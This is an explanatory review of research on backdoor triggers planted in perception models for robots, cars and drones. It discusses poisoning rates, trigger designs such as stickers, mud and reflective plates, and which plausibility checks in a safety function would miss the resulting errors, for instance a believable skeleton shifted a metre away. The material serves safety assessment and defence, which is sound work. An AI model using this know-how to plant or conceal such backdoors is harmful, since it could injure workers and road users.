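# Assurance evidence about backdoor triggers in safety-critical perception models

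## What is a backdoor trigger, and why does it matter for safety?

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works as its buyer expects unless the input contains a particular pattern, object or condition, called the trigger, in which case it gives a wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. Much of the research on backdoors concerns perception models, the neural networks that turn sensor data (mostly camera images) into a description of the scene. Engineers now put these networks in cars and industrial robots and are trying them in aircraft. A wrong description in any of these machines can injure people.

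### How a perception model learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, often millions of them. Nobody writes into it a rule for what a stop sign looks like. Developers collect images, attach the correct answer (the label) to each, and run a training program that adjusts the weights until the network's answers lie close to the labels. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that brought backdoors to image recognition, training looks for the weights

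$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a training image, $z_i$ its label, $F_\Theta$ the network with weights $\Theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how far the answer is from the label. The sum treats a false label exactly like a true one. If every image with a yellow square in it carries the label "speed limit", then weights that react to yellow squares make the sum smaller, and training will tend to find them.

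Developers judge the result on a test set, which is a collection of labelled images that they kept out of training.

Some networks choose from a fixed list of answers (classification) and others output continuous numbers (regression), a distinction that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Reading a traffic sign is classification, while pose estimation is mostly regression. A human pose estimator outputs the positions of joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists. An object pose estimator outputs a 6DoF pose, three numbers for position and three for rotation, which a robot gripper needs before it can pick a part out of a bin. Driver-monitoring cameras estimate head angle and gaze direction to determine whether the driver is looking at the road.

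Aircraft landing adds a step after the network. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a design in which a network marks known points of the runway in the camera image, such as its four corners. A separate solver, which has the true ground coordinates of those corners, then searches for the aircraft position and orientation from which they would appear at the marked pixels. The network never outputs a pose, but a wrong set of corners is enough to make the solver's estimate of the aircraft's position wrong.

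### A robot cell

In this invented example, whose numbers are all illustrative, an unfenced robot arm on a factory floor loads parts into a machine. Two cameras watch the area, a human pose estimator locates the joints of anyone nearby, and a controller calculates the distance from the arm to the nearest human joint. The arm runs at full speed when that distance is more than 1.5 metres, slows when it is less, and stops at 0.8 metres.

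In industrial robotics, this is called speed and separation monitoring. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the robot safety standard ISO 10218, explains that the required distance is calculated with a formula that includes the system's reaction time and the operator's speed. Camera-based versions exist in the laboratory. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) connected a pose estimator to a real robot arm, and in every trial the arm came to a full stop before the person could reach it.

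Suppose someone planted a backdoor in the invented cell's estimator, triggered by a printed badge on a worker's overalls. When the badge is in view, the estimator places every body joint a metre farther from the arm than it really is. A worker standing 0.6 metres away appears to be 1.6 metres away, and the arm continues at full speed.

### The stop sign of 2017

The badge is fictional, but its pattern comes from an experiment. In 2017, training a large image network took weeks on many processors, so users commonly paid a cloud provider to do it or started from a downloaded model. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, at New York University, asked what a dishonest provider could do to these users.

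They began with handwritten digits and then used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of images to the training data after pasting a picture about the size of a Post-it note on each sign, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They relabelled the copies of stop signs as "speed limit" but did not change the network's design.

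The network trained with the yellow square scored 89.3% on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor, and misclassified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. The network trained with the flower scored 90.2% on ordinary signs and misclassified 93.7% of the marked stop signs in the same way. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger can work on a physical object as well as in edited images, but one photograph of one sign is too little evidence to estimate how often it does.

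They concluded that testing on clean images alone cannot detect the attack, though their own figures suggest a small qualification. Average accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3% with the bomb backdoor. A buyer who compared the accuracy for each class with that of an honestly trained version of the model would have had reason to be suspicious, but a buyer who outsources training usually has no such version.

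The backdoor also survived retraining. Gu and colleagues adapted a network with the yellow-square backdoor to Swedish signs, using only clean images and retraining only its last layers. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean signs, better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a backdoor-free original. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, while the other network scored 70.2%. This effect is much weaker than on the US signs, but it means that a customer who does every later step correctly can still inherit a fault from a model that someone else trained.

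### Three measures of a backdoor

Nearly every attack paper since then reports the same quantities. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey, define them in the usual way. Altering training data so that the model learns what an attacker wants is poisoning, and the poisoning rate is the number of altered examples divided by the size of the training set. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model errs as the attacker intended. For the robot cell, with invented numbers:

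| Illustrative quantity | Backdoored estimator | Honest estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Altered training images | 200 of 20,000 (poisoning rate 1%) | none |
| Correct on 5,000 test images without the badge | 4,900 (clean accuracy 98.0%) | 4,905 (98.1%) |
| Person within reach, badge visible, reported as out of reach | 480 of 500 (attack success rate 96%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |

A factory that requires 97% on its test images would accept either estimator. The estimators differ only in the last row, which nobody can fill in without the badge.

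A pose estimator's joint positions are never exactly right, so evaluators have to set a tolerance for a correct prediction, say 5 centimetres, and decide how large an error counts as a successful attack. For structured outputs, Abbasi and colleagues broaden attack success rate to mean the fraction of triggered inputs that produce the misbehaviour the attacker wants. Two papers can therefore both report a 95% success rate for errors of quite different sizes. In *6DAttack*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues planted triggers in models that estimate the 6DoF pose of objects. They point out that the attacker has to control a continuous position and rotation, whereas a classic attack only swaps one class for another.

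### What a backdoor is not

In a backdoor attack, the attacker shapes the training or the finished model and later puts the trigger in front of the camera. Adversarial examples, the more familiar way to make a car misread a stop sign, target a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for a change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model err. NIST places these attacks in the deployment stage, after training has ended, and Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". Shortly before their paper, another group had designed stickers that made an untampered network misread a stop sign, but the patterns had to suit the network's existing weaknesses. A backdoor attacker can choose any sticker and train the network to respond to it.

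A defence against adversarial examples may therefore do nothing against a backdoor. Gu and colleagues expected this because recognising some property of an input and treating such inputs specially is within the intended use of a neural network. This is a good argument, since a stop sign is a small patch of red and white that should change what a car does, and a network that ignored every such patch would be useless.

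Ordinary failures need no attacker. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the supplier Bosch describe a road sign that requires drivers to stop but that the model fails to recognise because it resembles nothing in the training data. For runway images, Bruvik and colleagues mention mislabelled corners, misidentified runway edges and misleading light. Such failures occur as often as the conditions that cause them, and developers can reduce them by collecting more images of the rare case. More clean images of people in the robot cell, however, would not obviously weaken the link between the badge and the false distance, because none of them would pair the badge with the correct distance.

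The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Abbasi and colleagues report that attackers have used sunglasses and T-shirts as triggers, and a person can put on sunglasses without knowing about the attack. If the factory gives the badge to every new employee, the backdoor activates with no attacker present, and to an observer the result looks like an ordinary failure in an unusual group of cases.

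### Ways in

A model can acquire a backdoor when developers train it on a poisoned dataset, with images or labels that an attacker altered and published. If training is outsourced, the company running it can plant a backdoor and return a model that passes the customer's tests. Developers can also download a pre-trained model that already contains a backdoor and adapt it to their own task, as with the Swedish signs.

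It is hard to say how often backdoor attacks happen outside the laboratory. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, reports that a commercial scanner had examined 4.47 million versions of publicly shared models and flagged some 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These issues are of many kinds. Some are extra branches in a network's structure that resemble a backdoor, but according to the survey, no public analysis had shown that anyone could activate them. On that evidence, a backdoor in a deployed perception model has been shown to be possible, but no case has been confirmed, which makes it hard for an engineer to decide how much effort to spend on the risk.

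### The vocabulary of safety engineering

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an arm moving at speed next to a person in the robot cell. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor reads it before the system goes into service.

Road vehicles have the most developed set of standards, which classify harm by its cause. Functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, is freedom from unreasonable risk due to malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a camera that stops sending images. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, covers systems in which nothing is broken but the function is inadequate. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the standard ISO 21448, attributes such hazards to an incomplete specification or a component that performs too poorly. Bosch's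 unseen stop sign is a SOTIF problem. SOTIF also uses the term "triggering condition" for any circumstance that exposes an inadequacy, including heavy fog, so the term is much broader than "trigger".

Cybersecurity engineering deals with deliberate attacks. Its standard for road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434, sets requirements for cybersecurity processes and a common language for managing risk, without prescribing any particular technology (SAE International, *Road Vehicles*, 2021). A backdoor fits awkwardly into this division because an attacker causes it, but the hardware works perfectly while the backdoor does harm.

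### Good test results and a hidden danger

The work of Thumm and colleagues shows both how demanding the evidence for a robot cell can be and how limited. Collaborative robots commonly aim for "performance level d", which corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. To estimate this rate for their system, Thumm and colleagues multiplied the number of safety checks per hour (900,000, or one every four milliseconds) by the chance that a person's joint lies outside the region the system predicted for it, and by the chance that such a miss ends in a contact the system had judged impossible. They took the misses from recordings of one test subject in a public motion dataset, replayed them at random positions around a simulated robot 265 billion times, and counted four contacts. This gave an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour with 99.999% confidence, just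 inside the grade.

They say the number holds "under our test distribution", in which a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour, and they call it necessary but not sufficient for the grade. The guarantee for the prediction regions requires new situations to be exchangeable with the ones used for calibration, which roughly means that both come from the same mix.

If an estimator like theirs had the badge backdoor, the misses, the four contacts and the bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ would all stay the same, because the recordings contain no badge. But if one worker in the cell wore the badge and came within reach for 2.3 minutes an hour, then at the invented success rate of 96%, the estimator would report that worker as out of reach in nearly every image taken during those minutes.

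## What have triggers been shown to do to pose estimators?

The yellow square of 2017 could only swap one sign for another, whereas the invented badge moves a person by a distance that the attacker chose. Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, write a backdoor in a regression model as

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(\mathcal{A}(x)) = y_T$$

where $x$ is a clean image, $y$ the correct answer, $\mathcal{A}$ the operation that adds the trigger, and $y_T$ the answer the attacker chose, for example three head angles. A model that sorts signs into three classes can give only two wrong answers for a stop sign. A head-pose model can give infinitely many, some of them barely wrong and some wildly so. Du and colleagues therefore replace attack success rate with attack error, the average distance between $y_T$ and the model's outputs on triggered images.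 A small attack error means that the attacker has precise control.

In their definition $y_T$ is a constant, so the model gives the same output for every triggered image. The badge instead adds a metre to the true distance, so the false position moves with the worker. With human pose estimators, an attacker can also choose a label that does not describe a person. Researchers have tried all three kinds of attack.

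### Objects in the wrong place

6DAttack (Guo et al., AAAI 2026) shifts the estimated pose of an object. The attacker publishes a poisoned dataset but takes no part in training. Each altered image contains a rendered extra 3D object, such as a banana or a Rubik's cube, and is labeled with the main object's true pose plus a fixed shift. After training, adding the extra object to an image should be enough to shift the model's estimate by the same amount.

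The attacks targeted three estimators that work in different ways. PVNet, much like the runway design that Bruvik and colleagues analysed, locates known points on the object in the image and uses a geometric solver to compute the pose. DenseFusion combines colour and depth images and outputs the pose directly. PoseDiffusion reaches a pose by removing noise step by step. The images came from LINEMOD (13 household objects), YCB-Video (21 everyday objects) and, for PoseDiffusion, the apple videos in the larger CO3D collection. Poisoning rates ranged from 5% to 20%.

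Their main measure is ADD, the average distance between the points of the object's 3D model in the predicted pose and the same points in the true pose:

$$\text{ADD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} \left\| (\hat{R}x + \hat{t}) - (Rx + t) \right\|$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of $m$ points, $R$ and $t$ are the true rotation and position, and $\hat{R}$ and $\hat{t}$ are the predicted ones. A pose counts as correct if ADD is below a tenth of the object's diameter, which is 2 centimetres for an object 20 centimetres across. Guo and colleagues also report how many predicted poses are within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees of the true pose, and how many are within 5 pixels of it when projected into the image. On triggered images they apply the same tests with the attacker's pose in place of the true one, so a high score means the model often predicted a pose close to the attacker's.

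| Model, object and trigger | Poisoning rate | Clean images: correct by ADD | Triggered images: on the attacker's pose by ADD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFusion, cracker box, mouse | 0% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 5% | 100.00% | 56.23% | 100% |
| | 15% | 99.86% | 97.70% | 100% |
| PoseDiffusion, apple, Rubik's cube | 0% | 71.79% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 15% | 71.52% | 71.29% | 100% |
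| PVNet, can, mouse | 0% | 54.39% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 5% | 53.97% | 8.37% | 100% |
| | 15% | 17.99% | 15.48% | 100% |
| | 20% | 28.87% | 18.01% | 100% |

In the last column, Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful when the predicted pose fails all four of their tests against the true pose (ADD, position, rotation and pixels). Any badly wrong pose therefore counts, whether or not the attacker chose it. With 5% poisoning, the attack on PVNet has a 100% success rate on the can, but only 8.37% of the predicted poses matched the one the attacker chose. Guo and colleagues report that some triggered images produced no valid pose and others an unpredictable one, but they do not say how many of each.

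These outcomes have very different consequences for a robot that picks parts out of a bin. If the estimator returns no pose, the robot has nothing to reach for and will probably stop. An unpredictable pose may send the gripper into the side of the bin. A chosen pose lets the attacker decide where the gripper goes. DenseFusion's 97.70% overstates that control a little, because only 53.66% of the same answers matched the attacker's pose within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees. Guo and colleagues also write that ADD accuracy on the attacker's pose reaches 97% at a 10% poisoning rate, but the figure in their results table is 92.82%.

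Guo and colleagues describe the effect on clean images as negligible. This is fair for PoseDiffusion, and for DenseFusion if one looks only at ADD. By the 5-centimetre, 5-degree test, DenseFusion's clean accuracy on the cracker box fell from 100% to 91.46% at 15% poisoning. The claim does not hold for PVNet, whose accuracy on the can fell from 54.39% to 17.99%. An ordinary accuracy check against PVNet's published performance would have exposed that drop. They defend the PVNet result with the pixel measure, on which they say the loss always stays within 12%. It mostly does, but it was 13 points (97.03% to 83.72%) for a toy cat with a toy as the trigger.

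Some of this is probably noise. By ADD, the same cat model with the same trigger improved from 38.13% to 56.48%, and the can model did better at 20% poisoning than at 15%. Poisoning should not improve a model, so PVNet's results evidently vary a lot between training runs, and part of the 36-point fall on the can may be due to chance.

An attacker can also poison less of the training data. At 5%, the can model lost 0.42 points of clean accuracy, which nobody would notice, and still gave a badly wrong pose on every triggered image. An accuracy check is therefore a fair defence against precise steering of a weak model, but a poor one against an attacker who only wants the model to fail when the trigger appears. Guo and colleagues also tried retraining on clean images, which moved the predictions away from the attacker's pose but left them wrong.

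### People who vanish

Even a wrong pose signals to the controller that someone is there. In *Invisibility Cloak*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) sought a trigger that makes a pose estimator return nothing that looks like a person.

Human pose estimators mark a fixed number of keypoints on the body, 17 in the widely used COCO dataset. Some output the coordinates of each keypoint directly. Others output a heatmap for each keypoint, an image whose brightness gives the probability that the joint is at that spot, and software then takes the brightest pixel. Neither kind has an output that means "nobody", so Zhang and colleagues had to invent one. They compared four labels for the poisoned images:

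- the pose of some other person, which served as a baseline and does not make anyone vanish
- all keypoints at a single point, which leaves a skeleton of no size
- empty heatmaps, which work only on heatmap models
- the average output of a clean estimator on landscape photographs with no people in them

The landscape label cleverly exploits how a clean estimator handles images with no people. The estimator still has to put its keypoints somewhere, and Zhang and colleagues found that it puts them in nearly the same place every time, forming a figure whose head and legs have the wrong proportions. When a trigger makes the estimator produce this figure for an image of a person, the output looks like that of an empty scene to any software that reads it.

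They poisoned 100 images in each dataset, half as many as the 200 in the invented robot cell. That is 0.08% of COCO, 0.4% of MPII and 0.5% of CrowdPose. The trigger was a red square covering about 0.4% of the image. They tested two older estimators, DeepPose and ChainedPredictions, on COCO; the more accurate HRNet on MPII; and DEKR, which handles several people at once, on CrowdPose.

On clean images, the poisoned models scored about as well as the unpoisoned ones in every case. On triggered images, the landscape label generally worked best, followed by the single point and then the empty heatmaps, and all three beat the baseline. Using more than 100 poisoned images or a larger square helped little. Black and white squares worked worst, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how common those colours are in photographs. With DEKR, they made the model miss everyone in the picture at once,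 and they left the removal of a single chosen person for later work.

Zhang and colleagues measure attack success with average precision, the ordinary accuracy score for pose estimators, but with the attacker's label in place of the true pose. On COCO, this score counts how many predicted poses are close enough to the reference, averaged over ten levels of strictness. A clean DeepPose model scores 50.1% against real people's poses, and a clean ChainedPredictions model scores 61.0%. The landscape attack scored higher than these against its own label, because reproducing one fixed pose is easier than finding real joints. These scores don't measure the share of pedestrians who would go unseen. Zhang and colleagues support the claim of disappearance with example pictures, and they did not run a downstream program that decides whether someone is present.

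The paper also reports that more accurate estimators are less vulnerable, with DeepPose the worst affected and HRNet the least. This finding rests on three models and on the ratio of the attack score to the honest score. A better estimator has a higher honest score, which lowers the ratio even if the attack works equally well, so the finding is not a good reason to pick HRNet.

Two limits matter for the robot cell. Zhang and colleagues pasted the square into image files, and they studied only two-dimensional positions in the image, while the cell's controller needs three-dimensional distances.

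### Heads that face forward

Two bachelor's theses at TU Delft in June 2025 tested head-pose models, which estimate how far a head turns, tilts and nods. Two of the researchers behind the regression work of Du and colleagues supervised the theses. Both theses used the public Pandora dataset, with face crops of 100 by 100 pixels, and a small network, ResNet18. Each result comes from one training run with a fixed random seed.

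Coster (2025), in *Backdoor attacks on deep regression models*, trained models to report a head turned 90 degrees to the side whenever a small mark appeared in the image. When the mark was a single green pixel in the corner and 1% of the training images (roughly 1,060) were poisoned, predictions on marked images were on average 0.65 degrees from the attacker's target pose. The model's error on clean images was 1.67 degrees, compared with 1.70 for an unpoisoned model. A 4-by-4-pixel checkerboard that moved around the image needed more poisoning. Predictions missed the target by 0.39 degrees at 2% poisoning and 4 degrees at 1%. At 0.3%, the attack failed almost completely, with predictions 87 degrees off on average.

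Those thresholds are rough. The single-pixel trigger worked better at 0.1% poisoning than at 0.3%, which suggests that chance in training affects the results at such low rates. Coster also notes that 90-degree turns are rare in the data, which may have made the attack look stronger than it is, and that a mark drawn onto a file is less useful to an attacker than a physical one.

Gulyás (2025), in *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models*, changed the brightness of the whole image with either a smooth gradient from top to bottom or a wave pattern. The target was any pose with all three angles within 10 degrees of straight ahead, which a driver-monitoring system would take for that of an attentive driver.

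When the poisoned images also carried a false label of "straight ahead", a poisoning rate of 5% was enough for the gradient to put 99.95% of triggered images in the target range. This figure overstates the backdoor's effect, because about 27% of the images in the dataset show people who are facing forward, and these count as successes even without a backdoor. Gulyás therefore also measured the poisoned misclassification rate, the share of images of people looking elsewhere that the trigger moves into the forward range, which was 89.67%. Most of the rest were images that the model had already placed in the forward range without the trigger.

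The two measures differ more in an attack that left every label correct. Gulyás added the gradient only to images of people who were facing forward, so a reviewer who compared labels with pictures would find no mistakes. One model trained this way on a strong gradient put 28.38% of images in the forward range when the test gradient was weak, but its misclassification rate was only 3.94%, so the trigger had almost no effect. When the model was trained on a weak gradient and tested on a strong one, the misclassification rate rose to 76.38%. The attacker had to add the gradient to every forward-facing image in the training set, more than a quarter of the data, but the faint version is hard to see.

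A model can react most strongly to a version of the trigger that never appeared in its training data, so an assessor who found and replayed the poisoned images would underestimate the effect. Uneven light through a car's side window also produces a brightness gradient across a face, though Gulyás did not test whether natural light sets off the backdoor.

The thesis doesn't show how much the backdoor reduced ordinary accuracy, because Gulyás tested the honest and poisoned models on different kinds of data. The honest model had an average error of 2.74 degrees on a random fifth of the images, while the poisoned models had an average error of about 6 degrees on folders left out of training. A random split makes the test easier because it puts images from the same folder in both the training and test sets. Coster split the data the same way for both kinds of model and found almost no difference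 between them, so the split probably explains most of the gap.

Gaze estimators have the same weakness: *SecureGaze* (2025) describes backdoors in them that respond to physical as well as digital triggers.

### Movements that never happen

Some robots plan around where a person will be a moment later. A motion-prediction network uses a short history of a person's joint positions to forecast their movement over the next second or so. In *BadHMP*, Xu, Wang and Chang (2024) planted a backdoor in two such networks, with a movement as the trigger.

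The trigger was the left arm's motion from one recording, scaled to fit the body in another, while the other joints moved as before. In the poisoned training examples, the whole body then followed a path copied from the chosen recording. The forecast starts from the person's real position at that moment, so a person who makes the arm movement appears about to walk off along the attacker's path.

On Human3.6M, a large motion-capture dataset, a network trained on clean data made forecasts one second ahead that were off by an average of 118.3 millimetres at each joint. A network trained with 10% poisoned data was off by 121.1 millimetres on normal movements, but on triggered movements its forecasts were within 7.1 millimetres of the attacker's path. With 2% poisoned data, that distance was 13.8 millimetres. Further training on clean recordings weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. The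 precision on triggered movements is less impressive than it looks, because Xu and colleagues made all the poisoned examples, in training and in testing, from a single source recording, so the network had only one path to memorise.

Their check of whether the poisoned examples look natural bears more directly on safety. A person's bones do not change length and a body can only accelerate so fast, so bone length and acceleration are obvious things for software to test. The highest acceleration in the poisoned Human3.6M examples was 43.65 in their units, against 44.14 in the clean ones, and the average change in bone length was 239.08 against 238.87. The poisoned examples pass because the trigger and the false path both come from a real person's movements.

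The networks in this experiment took as input joint positions that another system had already measured, and nobody performed the arm movement in front of a camera. A factory could inspect its cameras and pose estimator, find nothing, and still have a backdoor in the network that uses the joint positions.

### Which errors would a safety function notice?

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) tested triggers on real robot arms, whereas Guo and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and the two students examined only the output of a network. The paper used a different kind of model, which turns camera images directly into arm movements. Five of the 50 demonstrations in the poisoned training set had been altered. Common workshop objects in the camera's view then made the arms carry out the attacker's movement, such as dropping a part while lifting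 it, in up to ten of ten trials on one robot.

In a safety function, software between the pose estimator and the arm can check whether an estimated pose makes sense. For example, the controller in the invented cell could check that bone lengths are plausible and that no joint moves faster than a person can.

A skeleton with all its keypoints at one point fails the bone check immediately. Empty heatmaps fail it too, because the software turns them into a cluster of keypoints in the corner of the image, as Zhang and colleagues found. The outcome then depends on how the controller handles a rejected skeleton. Many programs discard implausible detections as false alarms. If this one does, it treats the cell as empty and speeds up the arm, which is what the attacker wanted. If it treats a rejected skeleton as an unknown and stops the arm, the attacker has caused a nuisance stop.

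The landscape figure is harder to detect because it matches what the estimator returns when nobody is there. No test of the skeleton alone can distinguish a worker with the trigger from an empty floor, so other evidence is needed to show that a person is there. Zhang and colleagues suggest running an object detector before the pose estimator, but add that an attacker might poison the detector too.

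Real heads are never still for long, but the outputs of Coster's models stayed within a degree or so of the target. A driver monitor could therefore raise an alarm when the angles barely change for half a minute. Coster's target of 90 degrees would set off an alarm anyway, because the driver would seem to be looking out of the side window. Gulyás's forward-facing range would keep the monitor silent and leaves room for some natural variation.

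A controller should be able to detect a false forecast by comparing it with the position it measures 80 milliseconds later, as long as that measurement is correct. For triggered movements, a clean network's forecast was 37.1 millimetres from the attacker's path after 80 milliseconds, while clean forecasts normally miss the true position by about 12 millimetres at that point. The controller should therefore see errors about three times the usual size.

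The badge makes the estimator place a believable body in the wrong position, which is the hardest error for the checks to detect. The bones all have the right length, so measuring them doesn't reveal the error. The speed check helps if the badge comes into view while the cameras are already following the worker. At an illustrative 30 images a second, a one-metre jump between two images means a speed of 30 metres a second. If the worker walks in with the badge already showing, there is no jump, and the controller receives a person walking at an ordinary pace, one metre farther away than the real worker.

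## Do triggers work on real roads, runways and sensors?

Almost every trigger described so far was an edit to a file, except for the Post-it note on a stop sign and the workshop objects in front of the robot arms. To use the badge in the invented cell, an attacker would have to print it, and a camera would have to photograph it on moving overalls, at an angle, from several metres away, in whatever light the factory has. All of this changes the pixels that reach the estimator. The scene also differs from the training images, and a model that performs its ordinary task less well in a new place may also respond less reliably to the trigger.

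### Cones and mud on the road

A lane detector marks the lane boundaries in the image from a car's front camera, and the steering software keeps the car between them. Han and colleagues proposed traffic cones as triggers for lane detectors in 2022. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) re-ran that attack and compared it with a new one, in which an image generator paints a cone or a patch of mud into road photographs. They altered 10% of the training images and moved the lane lines in the matching labels 60 pixels to the side. In other versions, they rotated the lines by 9 degrees or removed them.

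On CULane, a large collection of city-driving images, a detector called LaneATT placed 75.01% of lane points within 20 pixels of the correct position when trained on clean data and 74.20% when trained on poisoned data. With painted mud in the image, 74.19% of the poisoned detector's points landed on the attacker's shifted lines, so it drew the false lanes about as well as the true ones. The cruder attack from 2022 reached 63.71%.

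Liao and colleagues then put two kinds of real cone on four closed roads, collected 100 images by day and by night, and ran them through the same detector. Attack success fell to 57%, and it was 62% on 50 images of real mud. They say a drop was to be expected because the detector had never trained on images from these roads.

These figures are shares of lane points, so a result of 57% could mean that the whole line moved in a little over half of the images, or that part of it moved in nearly all of them. A car's steering would respond differently in each case. Single images also don't show motion. Steering software that smooths the lines over time might filter out a false lane that comes and goes, but not one that persists for several seconds.

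Liao and colleagues simulated weather effects in software. Adding artificial rain to the 100 cone images lowered the success rate from 57% to 45%, blur lowered it to 48%, and partly hiding the scene lowered it to 49%. They call these drops slight, though rain removed about a fifth of the effect. On CULane's own night images, the painted mud worked less well than in normal light (67.42% against 74.54%), while the painted cone, which is easier to see in the dark, lost only four percentage points.

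The size of the trigger matters more than the weather. A painted patch of mud 40 pixels on each side gave the 74.19% above, and a patch of 10 pixels on each side gave 32.15%. Liao and colleagues probably trained a separate model for each size, because they report that the largest patches also hurt accuracy on clean images. If so, we can't use these results to work out at what distance one particular backdoor would switch on as the car approaches and the cone fills more of the image. An engineer would need that distance to calculate how much time the driver has left.

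Two of their other results show that the attack is easier than the main experiment suggests. Poisoning 1% of the images instead of 10% still gave 64.27%. Wenger and colleagues (2021) had linked a physical trigger's position to its success, so they built a method for finding the most sensitive spot on the road. But mud in random places still reached 68.52%, so an assessor can't assume that a trigger has to sit in one particular spot.

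### A reflective sign and a laser scanner

Many automated vehicles also carry LiDAR, a scanner that sends out infrared pulses and measures how long they take to return and how strongly. This produces a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness. A sticker that stands out to a camera may be nearly invisible to LiDAR, so a trigger for this sensor has to rely on how its material reflects infrared.

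In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) chose titanium dioxide for the trigger, a white pigment that scatters infrared light in many directions. They simulated the LiDAR points that a coated plate about 20 by 30 centimetres would produce and added them to the rear windows of cars in 15% of the training scans from KITTI, a public driving dataset. In the labels, they shrank or deleted the box that marks the car's size and position. For the test, they disguised a real plate as a "Baby on Board" sign, attached it to a car and recorded about 500 pairs of camera images and LiDAR scans from different distances and angles.

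The trigger made three LiDAR-only detectors shrink the car's box in 90% to 94% of cases. It did the same in 95.91% of cases on MVX-Net, which combines LiDAR with a camera. The camera images in MVX-Net's poisoned training data were unaltered, so the network could learn to follow the LiDAR signal even when the image showed an ordinary car. Making the car disappear from the detections worked 95.33% of the time on VoxelNet, one of the LiDAR-only detectors, compared with 93.87% for shrinking. It worked only 58.33% of the time on MVX-Net, so the camera gave some protection against disappearance but none against shrinking.

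These percentages seem to come from far fewer than 500 trials. When Chaturvedi and colleagues compared attack methods on MVX-Net, all four shrinking rates matched a whole number out of 49, and 95.91% is 47 out of 49. For a detector they do not name, the success rates by viewing angle were 91.67% from the left, 88.88% from straight behind and 96.42% from the right. These fit 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28, which add up to 46 of 49, or 93.87%, the same as VoxelNet's shrinking rate. If this reading is correct, the result from straight behind, where a following car would be, rests on nine recordings. A result of 47 out of 49 is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 99%.

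The small number of recordings hardly weakens the main finding, since older attacks that ignored the material succeeded only 34% to 50% of the time on the LiDAR-only detectors. It does weaken finer comparisons. For example, Chaturvedi and colleagues credit their model of reflected brightness for part of the success, but when they gave the simulated points random brightness, the attack still worked 91.83% of the time on MVX-Net, a difference of two recordings.

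### Triggers that have not left the computer

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, planted backdoors in several such models. For one backdoor, the trigger was a faint circle about an eighth of the car's width, and the car was labelled as road only if it was also red.

The model labelled 92.04% of the pixels on red cars marked with the circle as road when 20% of the training images were poisoned, and 86.23% when 5% were. Its ordinary accuracy barely changed. Zhang, Tian and colleagues write that the same circle on a car of another colour does nothing, but their tables give no success rate for marked blue or white cars. A model that had learned to react to the circle alone would also score 92.04% on red cars, so the evidence that the car must be red is weaker than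 the evidence that the backdoor works.

They drew all the circles in software. They suggest that someone could print the pattern and stick it on the back of a parked car, but they don't report photographing one. Some tests of the simpler attack, without the colour condition, hint at how much imprecision in placement it would tolerate. Moving the circle from the centre of the car to a random place on it lowered the success rate from 94.28% to 88.85%, and putting the circle beside the car lowered the rate to 70.14%.

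The headline figures are for cars, which were the easiest target. When Zhang, Tian and colleagues tried to make the model label other things as road, the attack worked on 74.98% of pedestrian pixels, 40.54% of rider pixels and 1.43% of train pixels. They attribute the failure on trains to how few the dataset contains. This suggests that an attacker needs many examples of whatever is supposed to disappear. People are common both in driving data and in the images that would train a robot cell's estimator.

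The evidence for aircraft comes from drone landing pads. Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues flew a camera over various pads for *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025). They extracted more than 5,000 images from the video and added a small chessboard pattern, the trigger, to 30% of the training images. The network's accuracy was 96.4% on clean images and 73.3% on data with the trigger. They report no flights over a pad with a physical chessboard pattern on it.

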